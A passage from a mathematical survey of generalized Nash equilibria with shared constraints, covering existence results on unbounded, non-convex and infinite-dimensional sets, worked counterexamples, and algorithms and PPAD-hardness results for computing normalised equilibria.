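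Scalzo proved that, on a connected space, the pseudo-continuous functions are exactly those of the form h(φ(x)), where φ is continuous and h is strictly increasing. In the example, φ is the profit and h adds the bonus. Calderón and Cotrina use this result to extend the theorem for quasi-concave payoffs to pseudo-continuous payoffs. They replace each payoff with its continuous φ_i, which is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy if the original payoff is. This preserves each player's ranking of outcomes, so the two games have the same equilibria, and the previous theorem guarantees that the new game has one.

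Morgan and Scalzo proved that equilibria exist when payoffs are pseudo-continuous, both on product sets and in games of Arrow and Debreu's type. *Remarks on Pseudo-continuity* (2022) later showed that these results are equivalent to the ones for continuous payoffs. The extension therefore allows jumps in the numbers that represent a player's preferences, but not abrupt changes in the preferences themselves.

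### Unbounded feasible sets

If R is unbounded, the payoff sum may have no maximum, and then Γ(x) is empty. One remedy is to choose a large M and look for a fixed point in R_M, the part of R within distance M of the origin. We then check that this point is still a fixed point when the bound M is removed.

**Existence on an unbounded set** (Calderón and Cotrina). Let R be closed and convex, and let every payoff be continuous and concave in the player's own strategy. The game has an equilibrium if there is an M such that R_M is non-empty and, for every x in R with |x| = M, some y in R with |y| < M satisfies u_i(y_i, x_-i) ≥ u_i(x) for every player i.

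Since R_M is compact and convex, the Nikaido–Isoda lemma gives a point x* in R_M with Ψ(x*,y) ≤ 0 for every y in R_M. Suppose some z in R outside the ball has Ψ(x*,z) > 0. If |x*| < M, a small step from x* towards z stays in R_M, and Ψ(x*,·) is positive there by concavity, a contradiction. If |x*| = M, the condition gives a point y strictly inside the ball with Ψ(x*,y) ≥ 0, and a small step from y towards z leads to the same contradiction. So x* is a fixed point of Γ on all of R.

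For example, let the two players with targets 1 and 1/2 choose any real numbers with x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The condition holds with M = 2:

- If x2 ≤ 0 or x2 ≥ 1, take y = (1, 0). Player 1 is then at the target, and 0 is at least as close to 1/2 as x2 is.
- If x2 is between 0 and 1, x1 must be below −√3, because |x| = 2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1. Take y = (1/2, 1/2), which puts player 2 at the target and player 1 closer to theirs.

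With payoffs x1 and 2x2 on the same set, the condition must fail for every M, because otherwise the theorem would give a variational equilibrium, and this game has none.

The condition fails when R is the set of positive pairs with x1x2 ≥ 1 and both players have the payoff −(x1² + x2²), although Calderón and Cotrina say that it holds. At a point x where the circle |x| = M crosses the curve x1x2 = 1, neither coordinate can fall unless the other rises, so only y = x leaves both players at least as well off. But the proof uses only the sum of the players' payoff changes, so Ψ(x,y) ≥ 0 is enough. This weaker condition holds for any M above √2 with y = (1, 1), which is the variational equilibrium.

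Two further theorems in the paper cover pseudo-continuous payoffs, with conditions on moves by one player at a time. The first assumes that payoffs are quasi-concave and have no flat regions below the maximum. It also requires that, at every x in R with |x| = M, each player has a feasible move that brings the profile strictly inside the ball of radius M, with the other players' choices fixed, and does not lower that player's payoff.

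The second theorem requires only quasi-concavity, but it also assumes that from every x in R outside the ball, each player can bring the profile back into the ball by changing only their own strategy, without lowering their payoff. A player can do this only if the others' strategies already fit in the ball. With two or more players, this bounds every player's strategy, so R must already be compact. The proof uses only a much weaker condition, that a player who could leave the ball from a profile in R_M always has a feasible strategy inside it that is at least as good.

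### A feasible set with a hole

Without convexity, an equilibrium may not exist even if R is connected and the payoffs are simple. Let R be the unit square without the open disc of radius 1/4 around its centre, and let

u_1 = −(x1 − x2)² and u_2 = −(x2 − 1 + x1)².

Player 1 wants x1 to equal x2, and player 2 wants x2 to equal 1 − x1. On the full square, the only equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2), which lies in the hole.

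To show that no other equilibrium appears, we measure both strategies from the centre, with a = x1 − 1/2 and b = x2 − 1/2. Player 1 then wants a = b and player 2 wants b = −a. R consists of the points (a, b) that satisfy a² + b² ≥ 1/16, with a and b both between −1/2 and 1/2.

For a given b, player 1 chooses a = b if that point is in R. Otherwise, player 1 has to choose the nearest available value of a, which is at the edge of the hole. The hole is symmetric, so if b is positive, the nearest value is on the positive side, and if b is negative, it is on the negative side. Thus player 1's best choice has the same sign as b whenever b is not zero. By the same argument, player 2's best choice has the opposite sign to a whenever a is not zero. This leaves three cases:

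- **Neither a nor b is zero.** At an equilibrium they would need to have both the same sign and opposite signs.
- **b = 0.** The hole forces a to be at least 1/4 in absolute value. Player 2's best choice then has the opposite sign to a, so it is not 0.
- **a = 0 and b is not zero.** Player 1's best choice has the same sign as b, so it is not 0.

There is no equilibrium. Rosen's map shows where the proof breaks down. The planner maximises

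−(y1 − x2)² − (y2 − 1 + x1)²,

which is largest at y = (x2, 1 − x1). In the centred coordinates, this sends (a, b) to (b, −a), a quarter turn about the centre. A quarter turn maps both the square and the disc onto themselves, so the new point is always in R. Γ is therefore a continuous function from R to R, and Kakutani's theorem fails only because R is not convex. The one point that a quarter turn leaves in place is the centre, which is missing.

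### Replacing convexity with the absence of holes

Blagojević and Schütte show that R need not be convex if it has no holes in the sense of homology. Homology uses algebra to detect separate pieces, loops that do not bound a surface in the set, hollow spheres and their higher-dimensional counterparts. A set is acyclic over a field k, such as the rational numbers, if it is non-empty and homology with coefficients in k detects none of these. Every non-empty convex or star-shaped set is acyclic, but a pair of points, a circle and the square with a disc removed are not.

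**Existence without convexity.** Let R be a compact absolute neighbourhood retract that is acyclic over k. If the payoff sum is continuous and every Γ(x) is non-empty and acyclic over k, the game has an equilibrium.

The retract requirement excludes sets that are too irregular at small scales. It holds, for instance, if every point has a neighbourhood that one can deform into a convex set without tearing or gluing.

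The proof uses the graph of Γ, the set of pairs (x, y) with y in Γ(x), and the two projections that send (x, y) to x and to y. The graph is closed for the same reason as in Rosen's proof. The pairs that the first projection sends to x form a copy of Γ(x), which is acyclic. Eilenberg and Montgomery proved in 1946 that, under these conditions, the two projections send some pair to the same point. That point is a fixed point of Γ, so it is an equilibrium by the last step of Rosen's proof.

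The punctured square satisfies every condition except that R must be acyclic. The condition that Γ(x) be acyclic can also fail, even with linear payoffs. Take the earlier channel that only one of two users can use at a time, whose feasible set is L-shaped and has no holes. Let the payoffs be (1 + x2)x1 and (1 + x1)x2. The planner sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). At (0, 0), Γ(x) consists of both these points, so it is not acyclic. Γ has no fixed point, yet (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both equilibria, because the idle user has no other feasible choice.

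Blagojević and Schütte also prove a version for best responses, in which each player's options must vary continuously with the profile. In one of their examples, stated here without a shared constraint, two players each choose a point in the unit square. Player 1's loss is the smaller of the two coordinate differences, so player 1 does best by matching player 2 in either coordinate. These best responses form a cross through player 2's point. The cross is star-shaped and therefore acyclic, though it is not convex. An equilibrium exists if player 2's payoff is continuous and quasi-concave in player 2's own choice.

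Debreu's 1952 theorem already covers this game, because the square and the cross are contractible. The new theorem adds cases where the set of profiles is acyclic but not contractible. Blagojević and Schütte build such examples from real projective spaces, and a simpler game illustrates the idea. Two players each choose a line through the origin in three-dimensional space. Player 1 wants to match player 2's line, while player 2 wants player 1's line turned by a fixed rotation. Each player's loss is the angle between the line they choose and the line they want.

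In three dimensions, the lines through the origin form the projective plane. This surface contains a loop that cannot shrink to a point, although going around it twice gives a loop that can. Homology over the rational numbers does not detect such a loop, because we can divide by 2, so the surface is acyclic over the rationals. The theorem therefore gives an equilibrium. For example, both players can choose the axis of the rotation. In two dimensions, however, the lines form a circle, and a quarter turn moves every line, so there is no equilibrium.

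Another approach is to replace the game with a convex one. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Mixed-Integer Variables* (2021) does this for games in which some choices must be whole numbers, and uses the convex game to characterise when the original has an equilibrium. An equilibrium of the convex game may be infeasible in the original, as (1/2, 1/2) is in the earlier game where two players each choose 0 or 1.

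### Strategies in infinite-dimensional spaces

The proof of the Nikaido–Isoda lemma applies Brouwer's theorem only to weighted averages of finitely many points, which lie in a finite-dimensional space even if R does not. An equilibrium under a shared constraint therefore also exists in Banach spaces whenever R is compact and convex, the payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy.

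It is difficult to have compactness and continuity at once. Under the usual distance, the set of infinite lists in Nikaido's example is not compact, because the lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere are all √2 apart. The set is compact under convergence in each entry, but then these lists converge to the list of zeros. If a player's payoff is minus the sum of the squared entries, it is −1 at each of these lists and 0 at the limit, so it is not continuous.

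Fan's version of the lemma applies to this payoff. It requires only that if y improves on x, then y also improves on all points close enough to x. Here y improves on x if the squares of x's entries have a larger sum than the squares of y's. Finitely many entries of x are enough to make its sum larger, and those entries change little at nearby points.

In December 2025, Bongarti and Hintermüller set out to extend existence in Banach spaces beyond shared constraints. They assume that:

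- each player has a non-empty, compact, convex set of strategies;
- each cost is continuous and is convex in the player's own strategy;
- the players' constraint correspondences have closed graphs and convex values;
- the pairs (x, y) in which every y_i is available to player i at x form a convex set;
- at least one profile satisfies all the constraints.

The weakened assumptions do not include lower semicontinuity of the constraints, which is hard to verify in function spaces. A convex graph guarantees lower semicontinuity in the interior of the set of profiles where every player has a feasible strategy, but in function spaces that interior may be empty. For instance, the set of functions with average zero has empty interior, because adding any small nonzero constant to such a function changes its average.

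Their proof follows Nikaidô and Isoda, and it works when all the players share one set R. If x is not an equilibrium, some player has a feasible move that improves the payoff sum, and the profile after the move is still in R. But the theorem also allows each player to have a separate constraint, and the proof fails in that case because one player's move may break another's constraint.

The theorem is false in this case. A counterexample uses the earlier tilted cone above the unit disc. Only player 1 has to keep the profile inside the cone, while player 2 can choose any point of the disc. Player 1 wants to maximize the height z, and player 2 wants to be at (cos z, sin z), a point on the rim. All the assumptions hold. If z = 0, player 2 chooses (1, 0), and player 1 then raises z to 1. If z > 0, player 2 chooses another point of the rim, where the only height available to player 1 is 0. So there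 is no equilibrium. If player 2 also had to stay inside the cone, (1, 0, 1) would be an equilibrium.

Bongarti and Hintermüller offer a condition named after Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz as an alternative to the convex graph. It implies that every profile in the product of the players' strategy sets satisfies all the constraints, so no player's choice limits another's and the game is an ordinary one on that product.

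For the shared case, suppose several firms feed gas or heat into a system whose state follows a linear partial differential equation. The state is then a linear function of the firms' inputs plus a fixed term, so an upper limit on the state at every point and time gives a convex R. Continuity depends on how much the equation smooths out irregularities. Parabolic equations, such as the heat equation, do this well enough that inputs that converge only weakly, like the lists above, often produce states that converge in the usual sense. Hyperbolic equations, which describe waves and gas flow, generally do not smooth the state.

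Bongarti and Hintermüller (2026), in *State constrained convex Nash equilibrium problems coupled with linear hyperbolic PDEs*, address this by assuming that the inputs enter the equation in a way that turns weak convergence into ordinary convergence. They apply this to the wave equation, a model of advertising, and a small gas network with an operator and two competing suppliers. The existence result builds on their earlier framework, so it is most secure when all the players face the same constraints.

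## Computing the fixed points, and how hard it is

Kakutani's theorem proves that Γ has a fixed point but gives no practical way to find one. The usual proof takes nearly fixed points with smaller and smaller errors, then uses compactness to obtain a convergent subsequence without identifying it. Brouwer's theorem, which supplies the nearly fixed points, does not give their location either. The proof of the Nikaido–Isoda lemma is by contradiction, so it does not locate a point with zero gap.

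A computer can evaluate Γ at a given x, because this only requires maximising a concave function over a convex set. Applying Γ repeatedly from a starting point leads to a fixed point in some games but not in others. In the duopoly with a cap of 1/2 on total output, the iteration converges because each step halves the difference between the firms' outputs. In the earlier game where Γ is a quarter turn about (1/2, 1/2), now played on the whole unit square, the iteration cycles through the same four points forever unless it starts at the centre.

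### Relaxation

The relaxation method moves only part of the way:

1. Choose a starting profile x in R.
2. Find a point y in Γ(x).
3. Replace x with (1 − t)x + ty, where the step size t is between 0 and 1.
4. Stop if the gap over R is small enough. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The new profile is in R because R is convex. In the quarter-turn game, half steps (t = 1/2) spiral into the centre, and each one multiplies the distance from it by about 0.71.

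For another example, let three firms have profits q_i(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) and a cap of 0.9 on total output. If the other two firms produce s in total, firm i would like to produce (1 − s)/2. If the three desired outputs add up to more than 0.9, Γ lowers them all by the same amount to meet the cap. Starting from zero, the firms always have equal outputs:

| Step | Output per firm, full steps | Gap | Output per firm, half steps | Gap |
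|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.225 | 0.0075 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0 |

From then on, full steps alternate between outputs of 0.2 and 0.3 per firm. Each firm wants to produce more at 0.2 and less at 0.3, but all three adjust at once and overshoot. Half steps reach the equilibrium, where each firm produces 0.25 and total output is below the cap.

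If the firms start with unequal outputs, Γ halves the differences between them, so a half step leaves three quarters of each difference. Half steps also bring the total to its equilibrium value of 0.75 within three steps. Half steps therefore converge to the equilibrium from every starting profile, but they usually never reach it exactly.

Berridge and Krawczyk, in *Relaxation Algorithms in Finding Nash Equilibria*, restate a theorem that guarantees convergence. R must be compact and convex, and Γ must be single-valued and continuous. The step sizes must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The remaining conditions concern the Nikaido–Isoda function Ψ(x,y). When Ψ is twice continuously differentiable, the main one is that its Hessian in x minus its Hessian in y is positive definite at y = x. This difference equals −(G + Gᵀ), where G is the Jacobian of the pseudogradient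 with equal weights, so the condition is Rosen's matrix test for uniqueness.

Berridge and Krawczyk report experiments suggesting that the theorem applies to coupled sets, but they do not prove it. Von Heusinger and Kanzow (2008), in *Relaxation Methods for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Inexact Line Search*, describe the method as finding a normalised equilibrium of a game with a shared convex set.

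They also warn that shrinking steps can be very slow. In the three-firm game, step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on take about 3,200 steps to reduce the differences between the firms to a hundredth of their initial size, while a constant step size of 1/2 takes 17. Berridge and Krawczyk used 1/2 in most of their experiments, although the theorem does not cover constant step sizes.

### Following the slopes

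Rosen proposed a method that uses only the slopes of the payoffs. Each player continuously changes their strategy in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest, at a speed proportional to their weight. At the boundary of R, the method removes the part of the movement that would leave R. Rosen proved that the profile converges to the unique normalised equilibrium for the weights r if the matrix test holds throughout R.

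To see why, let x* be that equilibrium and write

g(x,r)·(x − x*) = (g(x,r) − g(x*,r))·(x − x*) + g(x*,r)·(x − x*).

For x ≠ x*, the first term on the right is negative by Rosen's uniqueness condition, which follows from the matrix test. The second is at most zero by the variational inequality. Moving along g(x,r) therefore brings x closer to x*. The correction at the boundary cannot move x away from x*, because x* is in R.

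A computer has to take separate steps, so it repeats the projection map x → proj(x + τg(x,r)) from the section on uniqueness. Suppose that there are positive numbers m and L such that, for all x and y in R,

(g(y,r) − g(x,r))·(y − x) ≤ −m|y − x|² and |g(y,r) − g(x,r)| ≤ L|y − x|.

Expanding the square shows that one step multiplies the squared distance between any two profiles by at most 1 − 2τm + τ²L². If τ is less than 2m/L², this factor is below 1 and the method converges from every starting profile.

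For the three firms with equal weights, m is 1 and L is 4, so every τ below 1/8 guarantees convergence. Some larger values also work. For example, τ = 1/4 reaches the equilibrium from zero in one step. With τ = 1/2, the projection map equals Γ in this game, so its iterates alternate between 0.2 and 0.3.

*A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) notes that projection methods are particularly efficient when projecting onto the shared set takes little computation. Projecting onto the triangle x1 + x2 ≤ 1 takes a few lines of arithmetic. If R has several curved constraints, each projection can itself be a sizeable optimisation problem.

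The simple step can fail when the slopes neither fall nor rise on balance. For example, if two players choose numbers x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 and receive payoffs x1x2 and −x1x2, the only equilibrium is (0, 0). At any other point x, g = (x2, −x1) is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to x, so every step that stays inside the square increases the distance from the equilibrium, however small τ is.

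In this game, Ψ(x,y) is convex in x and concave in y. Flam and Ruszczynski base their algorithms on a property of such games, which is that a normalised equilibrium x* satisfies

Ψ(x*,y) ≤ 0 ≤ Ψ(x,x*) for all x and y in R.

The point (x*,x*) is therefore a saddle point of Ψ, so one can search for it by decreasing Ψ in x while increasing it in y.

### Minimising the gap

The gap over R, V(x), is zero exactly at the normalised equilibria for equal weights, so another method is to minimise it. V can have kinks where Γ has several values. von Heusinger and Kanzow therefore subtract a penalty for moving, as in the regularised map y_c, and minimise

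V_c(x) = the maximum of Ψ(x,y) − (c/2)|x − y|² over y in R.

V_c is zero at the same points as V, and it is differentiable if the payoffs are continuously differentiable. At each profile x, the algorithm tries a full step in the direction y_c(x) − x, then a half step, a quarter step, and so on, until V_c falls by a required amount. In the three-firm game, the same rule applied to V would reject the full step from 0.3 to 0.2, because V is 0.03 at both, and accept the half step.

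The convergence theorem needs a condition on the slopes, which ensures that V_c falls in the chosen direction unless x is already a normalised equilibrium. For quadratic payoffs, passing Rosen's matrix test with equal weights guarantees this condition. When the condition holds, every limit point of the search is a normalised equilibrium. The theorem does not require R to be compact, but without compactness the search may have no limit point.

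If the condition fails, the search can get stuck. Let two players choose numbers between 0 and 1. Player 2 wants to match player 1, while player 1 wants to be at f(x2), where

- f(x2) = 0.4 if x2 ≤ 0.3,
- f(x2) = 2x2 − 0.2 if 0.3 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6,
- f(x2) = 1 if x2 ≥ 0.6.

Each player loses the square of the distance from their target. The only equilibrium is (1, 1), because f(x2) is greater than x2 everywhere else. But the gap is

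V(x) = (x1 − f(x2))² + (x2 − x1)²,

which has a local minimum of 0.005 at (0.35, 0.3). A method that only accepts reductions in V cannot leave this point. Full steps of Γ, which failed for the three firms, go from here to the equilibrium in six steps.

Each evaluation of the gap requires a maximisation over R. Clason, Mazurenko and Valkonen avoid this in *Primal–Dual Proximal Splitting and Generalized Conjugation in Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization* (2019) by updating x and y together. Their algorithm moves x slightly down the slope of Ψ and projects it onto R, then moves y slightly up the slope and projects it onto R too. They prove that the algorithm converges for suitable step sizes if it starts close enough to a solution.

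All these methods look for normalised equilibria. *NashOpt* (2025) presents a Python library that can find every equilibrium of a game with quadratic payoffs and linear constraints. The library turns the equilibrium conditions into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each constraint in a player's multiplier conditions, such a variable can represent the choice between having no slack and having a multiplier of zero.

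### Numerical tests

Berridge and Krawczyk tested relaxation on a pollution game. Three firms along a river choose outputs x1, x2 and x3, and firm j earns

x_j(3 − 0.01(x1 + x2 + x3) − a_j − b_jx_j).

The cost coefficients a_j are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15, and the b_j are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.01. A local authority limits pollution at two monitoring stations, which gives two shared constraints:

- 3.25x1 + 1.25x2 + 4.125x3 ≤ 100
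- 2.29x1 + 1.56x2 + 2.81x3 ≤ 100 (coefficients rounded)

The payoffs pass Rosen's matrix test. Starting from zero, 20 half steps led to (21.14, 16.03, 2.728). Earlier work using Rosen's algorithm had found (21.149, 16.028, 2.722), with profits of 48.42, 26.92 and 6.60. The first limit binds there and the second has slack. The slopes at this profile give each firm a multiplier of about 0.574 for the first limit. A normalised equilibrium with equal weights requires this equality across firms. Firm 3 produces the least, and each unit of its output uses the most of that limit.

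von Heusinger and Kanzow solved the same game in eight steps, with c = 0.0001. Their algorithm accepted the full step every time, and V_c fell from about 91 to below 10⁻¹².

Full steps failed in their test with ten users of an internet switch. When every user started at 0.1, the values alternated between 0.1 and about 0.049. With the quarter steps given by the step-size rule, the search reached the equilibrium, 0.09 each, in seven steps. From unequal starting values between 0.10 and 0.19, it took 26 steps.

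### Reaching an equilibrium in finitely many steps

Most of these methods approach an equilibrium without ever reaching it exactly. Sultana and Valecha (2023), in *Finite Convergence Criteria for Normalized Nash Equilibrium through Weak Sharpness*, give conditions under which a proximal point method reaches a normalised equilibrium after finitely many steps. With equal weights, the method moves from x to the profile x′ that satisfies

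x′ = proj(x + τg(x′)).

This resembles the projected gradient step but uses the slopes at the new profile, so each step requires solving another variational inequality. The conditions are:

- R is closed and convex, and the payoffs are continuously differentiable and concave in each player's own strategy.
- For every y, Ψ(x,y) − (c/2)|x − y|² is convex in x.
- There is a γ > 0 such that V_c(x) is at least γ times the distance from x to the nearest normalised equilibrium.
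- The step sizes τ stay above some positive number.

The third condition is the restrictive one, because it requires the gap to grow in proportion to the distance from the equilibria. Under these conditions, each step that fails to reach an equilibrium is at least τγ long, for a suitable γ. The squared step lengths add up to at most D², where D is the distance from the starting profile to the nearest normalised equilibrium. With a constant τ, the method therefore reaches an equilibrium after at most D²/(τγ)² + 1 steps. Sultana and Valecha state a bound of this kind for quadratic losses.

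The third condition can hold at a corner of R. Suppose two players choose non-negative numbers with x1 + x2 ≤ 1, and each player's loss is the squared distance between their number and their target. The targets are 1 for player 1 and 3 for player 2. The normalised equilibrium is (0, 1), and with τ = 1 the method reaches it from (0, 0) in one step. The condition fails for the three firms, because the gap near their equilibrium is proportional to the squared distance from it. If their outputs are equal, each step divides that distance by 1 + 4τ, so the distance never reaches zero.

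### PPAD and approximate fixed points

A problem counts as efficiently solvable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

PPAD is the class of search problems that one can translate in polynomial time into this task: given one end of a path in an exponentially large network, and rules for computing each point's predecessor and successor, find any other end of a path. Another end always exists, but following the path can take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

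A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would yield polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, prove that finding an approximate Kakutani fixed point is PPAD-complete. An earlier version of the problem required a list of the corners of every set F(x), which doesn't work for general concave games. The 2022 paper instead describes each set by a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a point and either reports that it is in the set, up to a small error, or returns a hyperplane that nearly separates the point from the set.

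The proof that the problem is in PPAD divides a cube into small simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles. It colours each corner x according to the direction from x to the nearest point of F(x). Sperner's lemma guarantees a simplex whose corners have all the colours. If F(x) changes at a limited rate as x changes, and the simplex is small enough, it contains an approximate fixed point.

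Papadimitriou and colleagues then show that finding an approximate equilibrium of a concave game is also in PPAD. The problem is PPAD-hard even if the payoffs are strongly concave polynomials of bounded degree and each coordinate of a strategy varies independently between fixed limits. The joint feasible set is then a box, which is a product set, so the problem is PPAD-hard even without a shared constraint.

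"Approximate" means something different in each problem. An approximate fixed point x is within a chosen distance of F(x). At an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a chosen ε by moving alone. Such a profile may be far from every exact equilibrium (see the section on the product case). With an oracle that allows small errors, it may also violate the constraints slightly.

Some approximation is unavoidable because an equilibrium can have irrational coordinates. In the earlier game, where two players each maximise one coordinate of a point in the unit disc, the variational equilibrium is (1/√2, 1/√2). Papadimitriou and colleagues note that finding exact fixed points is usually hard for FIXP, a class that appears harder than NP.

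Kapron and Samieefar prove that finding approximate solutions of variational and quasi-variational inequalities is PPAD-complete. This gives another proof of PPAD-completeness for the games of Rosen and Debreu. They also describe convex sets by separation oracles. For quasi-variational inequalities, they assume that the feasible sets change at a limited rate. The sections in the tilted-cone example violate this assumption.

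### When a shared constraint makes the problem easier

Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimise f(x,y) and player 2 chooses y to maximise it, where f is convex in x and concave in y. If both players must keep (x,y) in the same convex set R, an approximate normalised equilibrium can be found in polynomial time under standard assumptions. This is because the pseudogradient g satisfies (g(w) − g(z))·(w − z) ≤ 0 for any two profiles z and w, and efficient algorithms exist for variational inequalities of this type.

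Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, show that the problem becomes PPAD-hard if the players have separate constraints. Their construction has player 1 choose x from a cube and minimise x·F(y), where F(y) = Dy + c for a fixed matrix D and vector c. Player 2 must choose y = x. At an equilibrium, therefore,

F(x)·(x′ − x) ≥ 0 for every x′ in the cube.

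Solving this inequality is PPAD-hard for general D. If player 1 also had to satisfy y = x, neither player could move alone, and every pair (x, x) would be an equilibrium.

The same construction shows that quasi-variational inequalities can be PPAD-hard even when the constraints are linear and the operator is monotone. For games with a shared convex set, Rosen's restriction to normalised equilibria has a computational advantage because it replaces a quasi-variational inequality with an ordinary one.

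Individual constraints also make correlated equilibria harder to compute. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile at random and tells each player their part, and no player can gain by deviating. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for most games without such constraints. But *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete when each player must keep certain expected costs within limits and those costs depend on the others' actions.

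*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) shows that correlated equilibria can be hard to compute even on a box. In two-player concave games where each player's payoff is quadratic in their own strategy, finding an approximate correlated equilibrium that uses only a polynomial number of profiles is PPAD-hard if the required error shrinks fast enough as the number of dimensions grows.

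Computing an equilibrium can be hard even when the payoffs are concave, and dropping concavity adds a further difficulty. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) extends earlier hardness results to zero-sum games on product sets. In these games, the payoffs need not be concave, and the goal is a local equilibrium, where no player can gain much by a small move.

These are worst-case results, so they do not show that a typical game is hard or give an exact boundary between easy and hard games. Rosen's matrix test identifies one class of easy games, but some games that fail the test are also easy, as the example with f shows.

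On a coupled set, the difficulty can also depend on which equilibrium one needs. In the earlier game with payoffs −x1² + 10x1x2 and −x2² − 10x1x2, the matrix test holds only if r_1/r_2 is close enough to 1. Someone who will accept any equilibrium can choose weights in this range, and the gradient method is then guaranteed to converge. Searching for such weights is a convex problem when payoffs are quadratic, because G depends linearly on r. A regulator who needs the equilibrium for weights outside the range does not have that guarantee.
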